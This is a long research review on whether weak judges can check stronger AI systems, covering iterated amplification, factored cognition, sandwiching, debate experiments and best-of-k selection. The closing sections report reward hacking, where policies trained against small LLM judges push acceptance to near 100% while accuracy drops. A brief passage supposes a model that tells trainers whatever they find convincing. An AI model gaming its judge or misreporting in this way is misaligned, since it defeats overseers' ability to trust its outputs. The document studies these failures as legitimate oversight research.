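Suppose a solution has 100 lines. The judge checks each line separately, gets each check wrong 5% of the time, and accepts the solution only if every line passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 checks are right is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6%, so the judge will reject nearly every correct solution because of at least one false alarm.

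Voting on each line solves this problem. A majority of nine independent votes is wrong on a given line about one time in 30,000, so all 100 verdicts are right 99.7% of the time.

However, the judge has to vote on each line separately. Suppose it instead reads the whole solution nine times, rejects it whenever any line looks wrong, and takes a majority vote over the nine verdicts. This also takes 900 checks, but each reading of a correct solution has a 99.4% chance of a false alarm, so the majority will reject almost every correct solution.

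Voting on each line also fails if even a few lines are too hard for the judge. Suppose two of the 100 lines use a theorem that the judge misunderstands, so it judges each of them correctly only 30% of the time.

| Votes per line | All 100 verdicts right, no line beyond the judge | All 100 verdicts right, two lines beyond the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 1.0% |
| 25 | Over 99.99% | 0.03% |

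With nine votes, the judge occasionally gets both difficult lines right by luck, but with 25 it almost never does. Its average error rate matters less than whether any necessary piece is too hard for it to judge.

### Iterated amplification and HCH

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method that relies on dividing hard questions. They call it *iterated amplification*, and it is meant for tasks that no person can do or judge directly, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. It works as follows:

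1. A person *H* receives a question and asks a model *X* several subquestions.
2. Separate copies of *X* answer them.
3. *H* combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. *X* learns to give that answer directly.
5. The process repeats with the improved *X*.

At first *X* answers at random, so *H* has to work alone and *X* learns to answer only simple questions. *H* can then leave those to *X* and answer slightly harder ones, which *X* learns next. There is no answer key, so what counts as a good answer depends on how *H* divides the questions and combines the results.

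For the transit designs, *H* might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. *H* can split the question about cost into construction and maintenance, and could estimate construction costs by finding comparable projects. *H* also has to make value judgements, such as how much risk the city should accept.

The team of *H* and several copies of *X* doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, *X* can still learn from their answers, and the next round starts with a better *X*.

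Christiano and colleagues tested the method by training a small model on five computational puzzles. In one, the model saw a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new place and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 moves. To find an item's place after 40 moves, the model can find its place after 20 and then work out where 20 more moves would take it. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide questions, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of them.

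But the experiments used a hand-written program in place of *H*. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments therefore don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

In 2016, Christiano described an idealised version of this process called *HCH*, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from a machine that responds exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. Each simulated person can therefore consult further copies. If each person works for one day and can ask ten questions, a full tree of consultations with ten levels provides about 1.1 billion days of work.

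HCH is the extreme case of replacing long thinking with many short efforts. It works only if each person either answers the question or divides it into simpler ones, since people who pass a question on unchanged will never produce an answer. It is also unclear what happens when an idea takes more than a day to learn. A person who has never studied calculus can't become fluent in it in a day, and each new copy would start from the same point.

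### People who see only one piece

*Factored cognition* means solving a complex problem by dividing it into small pieces that people or models can handle without knowing the whole problem. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied it in experiments with human participants.

Ought (2018) describes Relay, an exploratory project on how people divide problems when nobody imposes a structure on them. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports the results. In autumn 2018, 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems. Each worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for someone who hadn't seen them before.

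The players started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of total work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. A participant recalls in the comments that reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found in the time they had.

Relay tested the effects of short working times more than those of missing information, because the players could see the whole problem. Goldhaber and Evans also caution against concluding that this way of working is always inefficient, since most players attempted only a few problems and might have developed better strategies with practice.

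Ought then turned from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of experts' answers, which is closer to what a judge does. One expert was honest and the other malicious. Judges who could read only 650 characters had to identify the honest one by asking subquestions, which other judges settled in the same way. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that the method had not yet been shown to work reliably and that good strategies did not emerge on their own.

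Ought (2020) published fuller results from a simpler experiment. One expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges assessed each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

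| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges could tell some good arguments from bad ones without reading the review, but their estimates for the same step varied widely, and the results depended heavily on how Ought combined them. The table uses settings that Ought chose afterwards to keep the number of accepted false claims low. With two other settings, accuracy on the divided arguments fell to 59% and 55%. Ought also couldn't show that dividing the argument into subclaims was better than giving the judges the quotations directly.

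Some mistakes arose because the evidence didn't fit into a short quotation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which made the claim plausible. Clues throughout the review, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, showed that they were older, but it was hard to find one short quotation that made this clear. More votes on that step would not have given the judges the rest of the review.

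### A million moves without an error

Dividing a task worked far better in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. When leading reasoning models of mid-2025 had to write out the whole solution, they usually managed five or six disks but failed as the number grew.

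Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model that doesn't reason at length, and called it separately for every move. Each call received a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

For each move, they sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, this procedure chooses the right move with probability

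1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, it has almost no chance without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move.

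This is also more efficient than a fixed number of votes. Take the 100-line solution, with a 5% error rate and no lines that are too hard for the judge. Voting on each line until one verdict leads by four gets all 100 lines right 99.9% of the time, with an average of about 4.4 votes per line. Nine votes on every line take about twice as much computation and are slightly less accurate.

With a lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved the puzzle without error. Three votes settled most of the moves, though one took 18 rounds. The researchers had projected that it would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models they tested. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more overall, even with no mistakes, because it would still have needed over a million calls.

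Longer answers were wrong more often here, with errors in roughly one in 1,000 short answers but about one in ten of those longer than 700 tokens. A long answer to such a simple question often meant the model had become confused, so Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers over 750 tokens, as well as any in the wrong format.

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt already contained the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each call needs only the position of the disks and the previous move, whereas a single line of a proof rarely contains everything needed for the next step. The strategy also allows only one correct move at each point, which makes votes easy to count. The researchers could calculate every correct move, so they could measure the model's error rate before choosing how many votes to use.

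The model was capable of getting nearly every move right. In two tests on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong twice. Over the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would explain. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of these moves. On a task with less uniform steps, a single step that the model keeps getting wrong could ruin the result.

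Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. They wanted to know whether a model could carry out a very long plan, which they distinguish from the insight needed to devise one. A judge evaluating a new research paper rarely receives a complete strategy for doing so.

### Judgements that rest on experience

An experienced programmer may feel that code will be hard to maintain without being able to explain why. The feeling may be reliable because it draws on years of similar cases, but it doesn't come with small facts that a weaker judge could check. Ought found a similar problem in the film reviews. One paragraph conveyed the reviewer's good opinion of a film through a series of scenes, although no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality.

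Iterated amplification may partly avoid this problem, because the trained model doesn't have to follow the steps that produced its training answers. Christiano and colleagues expect the model may learn to treat some questions as a whole. But the training answers still come from *H* and the copies of *X*, so they have to be good enough for the model to learn the right intuition from them.

A weak judge could also check the expert's record instead of the expert's reasons. If the programmer has predicted the maintenance costs of 200 earlier projects, the judge can compare those predictions with the actual costs. This works when results arrive reasonably soon and the new case resembles the old ones, so it is much less useful for a decision whose effects will take decades to appear or a situation nobody has faced before.

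### Knowledge that questions may not bring out

Christiano has also described a problem with his own method, *inaccessible information*. Roughly, information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. A trained model may use other information that people can't reliably get out of it.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world with machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there could train a model on the planets' past positions and find that it accurately predicted future ones. They could check each prediction by looking at the sky, but they would not learn the laws of motion from the predictions alone.

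Asking the model to explain itself may not help. In one of Christiano's examples, a model learns to predict what a person called Alice will say, and in doing so builds some representation of what she is thinking. Its trainers can check what she says but not what she thinks. If they reward plausible answers about her thoughts, the model may learn to give whatever answer the trainers find most convincing, even if its predictions rely on something different.

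Dividing the question doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a policy recommends a metal alloy for a bridge because of patterns it has learned from millions of test results. A judge can ask about cost, strength and corrosion, and then ask smaller questions about each. But if the recommendation depends on a pattern that the policy can't explain in terms the judge can check, the judge will eventually have to accept an answer without checking it. A search engine can help the judge check a recorded fact, such as the opening date of a railway station, but nobody has written this pattern down.

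Christiano still thinks amplification could close other gaps between people and the models they train, such as those in speed and experience. He also suggests using each version of a model to help check the next, slightly more capable one, though he doesn't present this as a solution. He thinks neither amplification nor debate is likely to be enough on its own, because each would eventually fail to bring out some knowledge.

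### Choosing the right pieces

The judge can get every piece right and still reach the wrong verdict if the pieces leave out something important, such as the patient's kidney disease in the drug dose example.

Ought's judges made a similar mistake. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Each sounded relevant, but none established that the reviewer was glad to see the politics spread. The reviewer was actually glad to see the film's artistic approach to history spread. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

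Researchers usually treat the choice of subquestions as another question to divide. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable model could take over the search for useful subquestions. Meyerson and colleagues tried an early version of this, in which some calls to the model proposed ways to split a task in two and others voted on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but good ways to divide that task are already well known.

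On an unfamiliar problem, voting on proposals will help only if the judge knows enough to prefer the better ones. A developer can instead ask an expert to write the list of checks once, then have weak judges apply it to thousands of answers. This makes sense for routine work such as checking prescriptions, but less sense for a research result that needs its own list.

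## Whether more time lets non-experts check expert answers

A person checking an answer outside their own field can stop and learn the subject, which a language model cannot do while it works on a verdict.

Suppose a historian has to grade the chemistry answer from the opening example. In ten minutes, she can read the half-page argument closely and notice that two of its steps contradict each other. Careful reading of this kind mostly corrects reasoning-bound errors. In an afternoon with a search engine, she can look up the compound's properties, which corrects knowledge-bound errors if she finds the right fact and understands it. In a few years, she could take a degree in chemistry, but that would make her a more capable judge, so it is debatable whether it still counts as giving a weak judge more time.

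### Enough time to read

Time makes a large difference when the answer is in a text that the judge could understand but hasn't finished reading. Bowman and colleagues asked people four-option multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on short stories of about 5,000 words. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had five. Four participants averaged 48.6%, while readers with no time limit had scored 93.5% in earlier tests.

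A fifth participant scored 89% in the same five minutes. The researchers suspected an unusual talent for speed-reading but couldn't fully rule out cheating, and they left this person out of the results. If they were right about the talent, five minutes was enough time for this reader.

Adding a minute helps much less. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) reports a pilot with similar stories and time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed, and tended to be slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. At a normal reading speed, people can read at most about 13% of a story in 120 seconds, so all three groups had to skim. We therefore can't infer from the pilot what an extra half hour would do.

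In the main experiment, workers had up to 90 seconds, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. But workers chose how much time to use, and a slow reader may need 80 seconds to find what a fast reader finds in 50, which would hide any benefit of the extra time. Most workers also submitted their answer early, after a median of 54 to 69 seconds depending on what they could see, so a higher limit would not have helped them.

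### Sandwiching

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. The method is called *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using any method they like except help from experts or material that experts have written.
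2. They stop when they believe they have succeeded.
3. Experts then mark the result.
4. The researchers repeat the process with other methods, looking for one that works on the first attempt, before any expert has given feedback.

For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. Doctors would then assess the advice, which experts won't be able to do once models know more than all of them.

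In strict sandwiching, non-experts can't use expert material, so they can't look up the answer or study a textbook, as the historian could. Anything they learn about the subject has to come from the model, which may be wrong.

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and an answer key took the place of the experts. The two tasks were QuALITY, with the five-minute limit, and MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test. MMLU had no time limit, but participants couldn't search the web. For each task, participants answered one set of 100 questions with the model's help and another set of 100 without it.

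| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimates for experts (MMLU) or untimed readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The MMLU result for participants alone is informative about time. They could think for as long as they liked, were paid by the hour and still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. Many of the questions require specialised knowledge, which they couldn't look up. (The researchers don't report how long they took, and correct answers earned no bonus, so some may have given up early.)

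People and the model did better together than either did alone, partly because the participants found ways to check what the model told them. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then found it in the story. On MMLU, they asked about individual facts before asking about the whole question, or restarted the conversation to see whether the model would give the same answer. They learned to trust its facts more than its long arguments or arithmetic.

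On MMLU, voting raised accuracy by 8.8 points when participants worked without the model, presumably because they knew different things, but by only 2.6 points when they could consult the model. All four participants consulted the same model, so they may often have accepted the same false claims.

The model also raised people's average confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU. When the combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, which the researchers counted as 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. A developer who sent only the doubtful cases to an expert would have missed these mistakes.

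The experiment is small, and two features may have inflated its results. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody could provide in real oversight, although their accuracy barely improved as they went along. The researchers also excluded one participant from each task for doing too well alone.

The model is long obsolete, and sandwiching has become harder to arrange because it needs experts who are clearly better than the model being tested. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra answered 96% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. On questions like these, the experts marking its answers may be little better than the model.

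### Arguments in place of the text

A judge without time to read a whole story could read a short argument about it instead. Several experiments have tested this with human judges on QuALITY, using one correct and one incorrect option per question.

In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired writers who had read the stories to argue for each option in at most 500 characters and support it with short quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. One group saw only the story, another also saw the quotations, and a third saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an option when its argument was longer, whether or not it was correct.

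The writers in the first experiment hadn't responded to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added replies. The judges were the better half of a pilot group and had up to five minutes for each verdict. Arguments and replies still didn't help. Of the questions they chose to answer, judges who saw them got 78% right, and those who saw only the story and quotations got 81% right, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the incentives to favor abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, both figures were 83%.

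Later experiments were more encouraging, although their judges couldn't read the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited most of their participants from New York University's debate team. Two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them and decided when to stop. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

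In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. They recruited 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words.

| Help for the judge | Time or length | Could the judge read the story? | Accuracy | Accuracy in the control condition |
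|---|---|---|---|---|
| One argument per side | 90 seconds | Yes | 68–72% | 72–74% with quotations but no arguments, 63–70% with only the story |
| Arguments and replies | Up to 5 minutes per verdict | Yes | 78% | 81% with quotations but no arguments |
| Debate between people | 2.7 rounds on average | No | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Debate between models | 3 rounds, at most 900 words | No | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% with only the question |

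The ranges in the first row reflect different ways of choosing the incorrect option, and the second row leaves out abstentions.

Surprisingly, the judges who never saw the story did best. But the experiments also differed in the judges' training, the choice of questions and the amount the judges had to read, so we can't attribute the whole difference to debate. The fairest comparisons are within each row. In the last two experiments, a second debater raised accuracy by about 10 points. Khan and colleagues' judges also came close to the 89% that untimed readers scored on the difficult part of QuALITY, from which the questions came. But the researchers kept only the clearest questions from that part, and readers would probably score higher on those.

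In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were less accurate with a single human consultant than with opposing debaters, even though the consultant sessions were longer and revealed more evidence. They lasted 4.0 rounds on average and revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 2.7 rounds and 3.5% for debates. When the consultant was defending the wrong answer, judges believed that answer 40% of the time.

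Khan and colleagues tested whether conversation helps judges by letting some question the debaters after each round while others only read a finished transcript. The two groups were equally accurate, though the researchers had expected questions to help judges resolve whatever they were most unsure about.

Michael and colleagues also put a price on time. A judge's score was

*S* = log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

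where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge at 80%, another round was worthwhile if it raised that figure to about 83%. This is a small price, but in a quarter of the wrong verdicts after debates between people, the judge had stopped after one round. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and stopped at once, before anyone could challenge the new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations.

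Extra time would have been less useful for other mistakes. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had failed to use important evidence from the story. (There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, and each could have several causes.) Khan and colleagues also found that the most common cause of their judges' errors was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because the model had chosen poor quotations.

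The judges of these stories had no opinion beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy.

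These stories are all in ordinary English, so anyone who reads the right paragraph can understand it. The debaters' only advantage was access to the text, and quoting it could remove that advantage. Our historian, by contrast, already has the whole chemistry argument. A debater can show her a sentence from a chemistry paper, but she may not know whether it applies to this compound. Khan et al. and Michael et al. both warn that their results may not carry over to differences in skill.

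### Looking things up

A search engine is more useful to a human judge when the answer is written down somewhere in a form that a non-expert can recognise.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who used an AI assistant to check facts in AI-written answers. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at deciding when to trust it. As in the single-turn experiment, where quotations helped judges and arguments didn't, the useful help gave people something to check.

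Jain and colleagues also found that using the AI's rating when it was confident and the human's when it wasn't gave better results than relying on either alone. A developer could therefore have people check only the answers the AI is unsure about, though this wouldn't catch mistakes the AI is confident about.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judging long answers by GPT-4 could research the claims online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. One group also received research guidance from GPT-4 itself, though a model that has misunderstood a question may suggest searches that miss the mistake. The paper concludes that it is hard to give judges in this position meaningful help.

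Some questions are designed so that searching isn't enough to answer them. GPQA-Diamond is drawn from a larger set of such questions, described in *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023). An outsider may find every relevant page and still not know how to combine them. If the historian finds three reactions that her compound can undergo, she still has to work out which will happen under the conditions in the question.

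A person who fails to answer such a question might still be able to check someone else's answer. She can see from a worked answer which reaction the policy chose and why, so she can search for that reaction and the conditions it requires. This is a much narrower task than choosing among four options with no explanation. But a wrong answer will also direct her search, and it may lead her to a true fact that has no bearing on the question.

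### Hours spent on peer review

Peer reviewers at scientific journals check difficult work in limited time, so peer review offers some evidence on whether judges who spend longer do better work. Because reviewers usually know the field, this evidence doesn't show how an outsider would do.

In 1998, Black and colleagues studied reviews of 420 manuscripts submitted to the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Four editors rated the reviews, and the reviewers reported how long they had spent on them. According to Michael Callaham and John Tercier's summary in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (2007), time spent did not predict quality once the analysis accounted for other characteristics. Reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these characteristics explained only 2% of the variation in quality.

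The extra hours may still have helped. Suppose a specialist finds the main flaw in a paper in two hours, and a reviewer from a neighbouring field needs six. If their reviews are equally good, a study of the two would find no link between time and quality, even though the second reviewer would have missed the flaw after two hours. Reviewers may also spend longer on papers that are harder to assess. And the editors rated each review as a whole rather than counting how many of the paper's errors the reviewer caught.

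Callaham and Tercier assessed 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers at another journal. Reviewers did better if they were less than ten years out of training or worked in a teaching hospital. The study didn't examine time spent reviewing. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a 2007 letter to the journal, Kulstad suggested asking reviewers how long they had spent, perhaps only whether it was more or less than four hours. The answers would have the same weakness as the *BMJ* figures, because reviewers would still decide for themselves how long to spend.

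A stronger test would assign reviewing time at random and use papers with known errors. Researchers could insert a wrong sum, a misquoted source and an unsuitable statistical method, then give some reviewers two hours and others ten. If the extra time helped reviewers find the sum and the misquotation but not the unsuitable method, it would have improved their reading and searching without giving them expertise. Researchers have already planted errors to test peer review, but *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), an editorial, says there is little objective evidence that reviewers find even planted errors. It also cites a randomised trial in which training had only a small, short-lived effect on reviewers' performance.

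In mathematics, even experts with years to spend have had difficulty checking a proof. The *Kepler conjecture* is the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, relying heavily on computer calculations. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the full proof didn't appear in print until 2006 because the referees had so much difficulty verifying it.

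In January 2003, before the proof was fully published, Hales announced a project to write it in a form that a computer could check. The 2015 paper presents the result, which uses HOL Light and Isabelle, two programs that do much the same job as Lean. An ordinary processor can check the main statement in about five hours, but that statement only reduces the conjecture to three further claims that require heavy computation.

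The project took far more work than an ordinary review, but that work went into preparing the proof so that a program could check it without relying on a referee's stamina or skill. A non-expert can run the program, but as with Lean, someone who understands the subject still has to check the formal statement. The historian couldn't use this method for most questions in chemistry.

### When the non-expert has become an expert

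None of these experiments gave people weeks or months to study a subject, so they don't show how long an outsider would need. With enough time, many outsiders would clearly succeed, since every chemist was once unable to answer graduate-level chemistry questions. But they may succeed only because studying has made them strong judges.

After the historian has spent a month checking one answer, a researcher could test whether she has become more capable in general by giving her new questions from the same area, with an ordinary budget of an hour for each. If she does no better than before, the month's work applied only to that one verdict. If she now answers most of them, she has become more capable, and a fair comparison would treat her as a different judge.

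In their experiment, Bowman and colleagues similarly didn't count someone who already knew the answers as a non-expert, whatever their job or qualifications. They excluded one participant from the MMLU results who had scored 84% alone, more than the model scored with any method they tried. They thought this person was unusually good at trivia.

In practice, people become experts gradually and unevenly. Someone who looks up the accounting rule for low-value assets to check the telephone lease can check the next telephone lease much faster, but still knows nothing about pensions. Looking up a rule counts as greater capability if the person can use it again, and otherwise as a larger budget.

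Human judges differ most from current language models in that they keep at least some of what they learn from one answer to the next. A model's parameters don't change while it reasons, so after spending 10,000 tokens on one answer it starts the next with the same knowledge as before, unless the developer saves its notes or trains it further. If the historian studies for 300 hours and then checks one answer, that verdict takes 300 hours of study. If she goes on to check 1,000 answers in the same area, the study adds only 18 minutes to each. Long study therefore makes much more sense for a steady supply of similar questions than for a single unusual one.

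She also has to know when she has learned enough, and her confidence is an unreliable sign of that. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were overconfident whenever they were at least 90% sure, even after debates. A beginner who has never heard of the lower dose for kidney patients won't notice that anything is missing. Test questions with known answers can reveal such gaps, but an expert has to write them.

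Study is also slow. By the time the historian finishes a four-year degree, the developer will probably have replaced the policy several times. She can also learn only what human experts already know from textbooks and teachers. If the policy's answer goes beyond that, she, like her teachers, can check it only by doing new research or testing its predictions in a laboratory.

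## When verdicts are used to select or train the policy

In most of the experiments so far, judges graded a fixed set of answers, and their verdicts were not used for selection or training. Average accuracy describes such a judge fairly well, because every answer counts equally. But picking the best-scored of many answers, or training the policy on the scores, favors answers the judge overrates, so a kind of mistake that is rare on a benchmark can affect most of the answers that are picked or reinforced.

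### A small best-of-*k* example

Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time. The judge gives every correct answer 8 points out of 10. It gives most wrong answers 4 points, but it gives 10 points to one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 2% of the policy's answers. Given one correct and one wrong answer, this judge prefers the correct one 95% of the time, which would be an excellent benchmark result.

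The developer samples *k* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. That answer is correct if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no overrated one, which has a probability of

0.98<sup>*k*</sup> − 0.38<sup>*k*</sup>.

The last column of the table assumes that extra thinking lets the judge recognise half of the overrated answers and give them 4 points.

| Answers sampled | Chosen answer correct, 2% overrated | Chosen answer correct, 1% overrated |
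|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 72.4% | 85.1% |
| 64 | 27.4% | 52.6% |

If 2% of answers are overrated, choosing from four works best, and choosing from 26 or more is worse than always taking the first answer. Halving the overrated share raises that threshold to 51 answers, but results still eventually decline as more answers are added.

Voting would help only if the 10 points were noise, so that the same answer usually got 4 points on another reading.

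### How many samples are too many

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, work out the mathematics of this trade-off for a simple case in which every answer is a number. The policy is a statistical model that has learned from examples. Its answers to a given question form a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *s*². The correct answer is μ<sub>T</sub>, while the judge acts as if it were μ<sub>R</sub> and scores an answer *y* at

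*r*(*y*) = −(*y* − μ<sub>R</sub>)².

The developer draws *k* answers and picks one with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*r*/*T*</sup>. The temperature *T* controls how strictly the choice follows the scores. At *T* = 0 the developer always takes the top-scoring answer, and at a very high temperature the choice is almost uniformly random. The error is the average squared distance between the chosen answer and μ<sub>T</sub>.

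In a hypothetical example, the correct answer to a question is 11, the policy's answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge favors answers close to 14. A single answer has an average squared error of 5. Taking the better-scoring of two answers lowers the error to about 2.7, because selection shifts the choice upward, toward the correct answer. But with unlimited answers, the judge can always choose one next to 14, and the error rises to (14 − 11)², or 9.

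Halder and Pehlevan show that this pattern is general. More samples keep reducing the error if the judge is close enough to the truth, but if it is badly wrong, the error can rise once the number of samples passes a finite optimum. At zero temperature, the error settles at (μ<sub>R</sub> − μ<sub>T</sub>)², however many samples the developer draws.

With a perfect judge and many samples, the error at zero temperature is about

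(π*s*²/*k*²) × *e*<sup>(*m* − μ<sub>T</sub>)²/*s*²</sup>.

The 1/*k*² appears because the closest of *k* answers typically lies at a distance proportional to 1/*k* from the target, and the error is the square of that distance. Doubling the number of samples therefore removes three quarters of the error. The other factor grows quickly as the centre of the policy's answers moves away from the truth, because fewer answers land near it.

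The analysis also extends to any policy and any scoring rule. At high temperatures, the first effect of selection depends only on whether higher scores go with lower error, which is roughly what a benchmark measures. The next effect depends on whether the large errors occur where the scores are most extreme. This effect grows as selection becomes stricter and can cancel the benefit, so two judges with similar benchmark results may produce quite different outcomes when a developer uses them for selection.

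To test these predictions, Halder and Pehlevan had Llama-3-8B-Instruct solve grade-school math problems from GSM8K, while Mistral-7B-Instruct scored the solutions from 0 to 10. As predicted, the error was lowest at a finite number of samples and a temperature above zero. The "weak" judge was Mistral with a short prompt, and the "strong" judge was the same model with a detailed prompt. The detailed prompt lowered the best temperature, so a developer could follow the better judge more strictly, but the best number of samples stayed about the same.

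A better judge made more difference than a better prompt. Selecting with the Mistral judge raised Llama's accuracy by only 1 point, while selecting with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model of about the same size, raised it from 77% to 87%. With this judge, the error fell almost steadily as samples were added, but far more slowly than 1/*k*². In their conference slides, Halder and Pehlevan report fitted exponents of 0.187 for Llama and 0.063 for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 2 in the simple model. Doubling the samples therefore removed about 12% of the error for Llama and 4% for DeepSeek-R1. Their broader theory allows for such slow declines when a policy rarely produces answers close to the target.

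Neither comparison varied how long the judge thought. In the terms of the model, extra thinking helps most if it moves μ<sub>R</sub> towards μ<sub>T</sub>.

### From selection to training

Selection can only choose among answers the policy already gives, but training can make an overrated answer common. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In the example where ordinary wrong answers score 4, correct answers 8 and overrated answers 10, training reinforces the overrated answers most from the start. Once they outnumber the ordinary wrong answers by more than two to one, the average exceeds 8, and training starts to make correct answers less likely.

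Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on GSM8K with judges of various sizes. The judges saw no reference and answered only "Yes" or "No". The table shows results for the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters, on new problems over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
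| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

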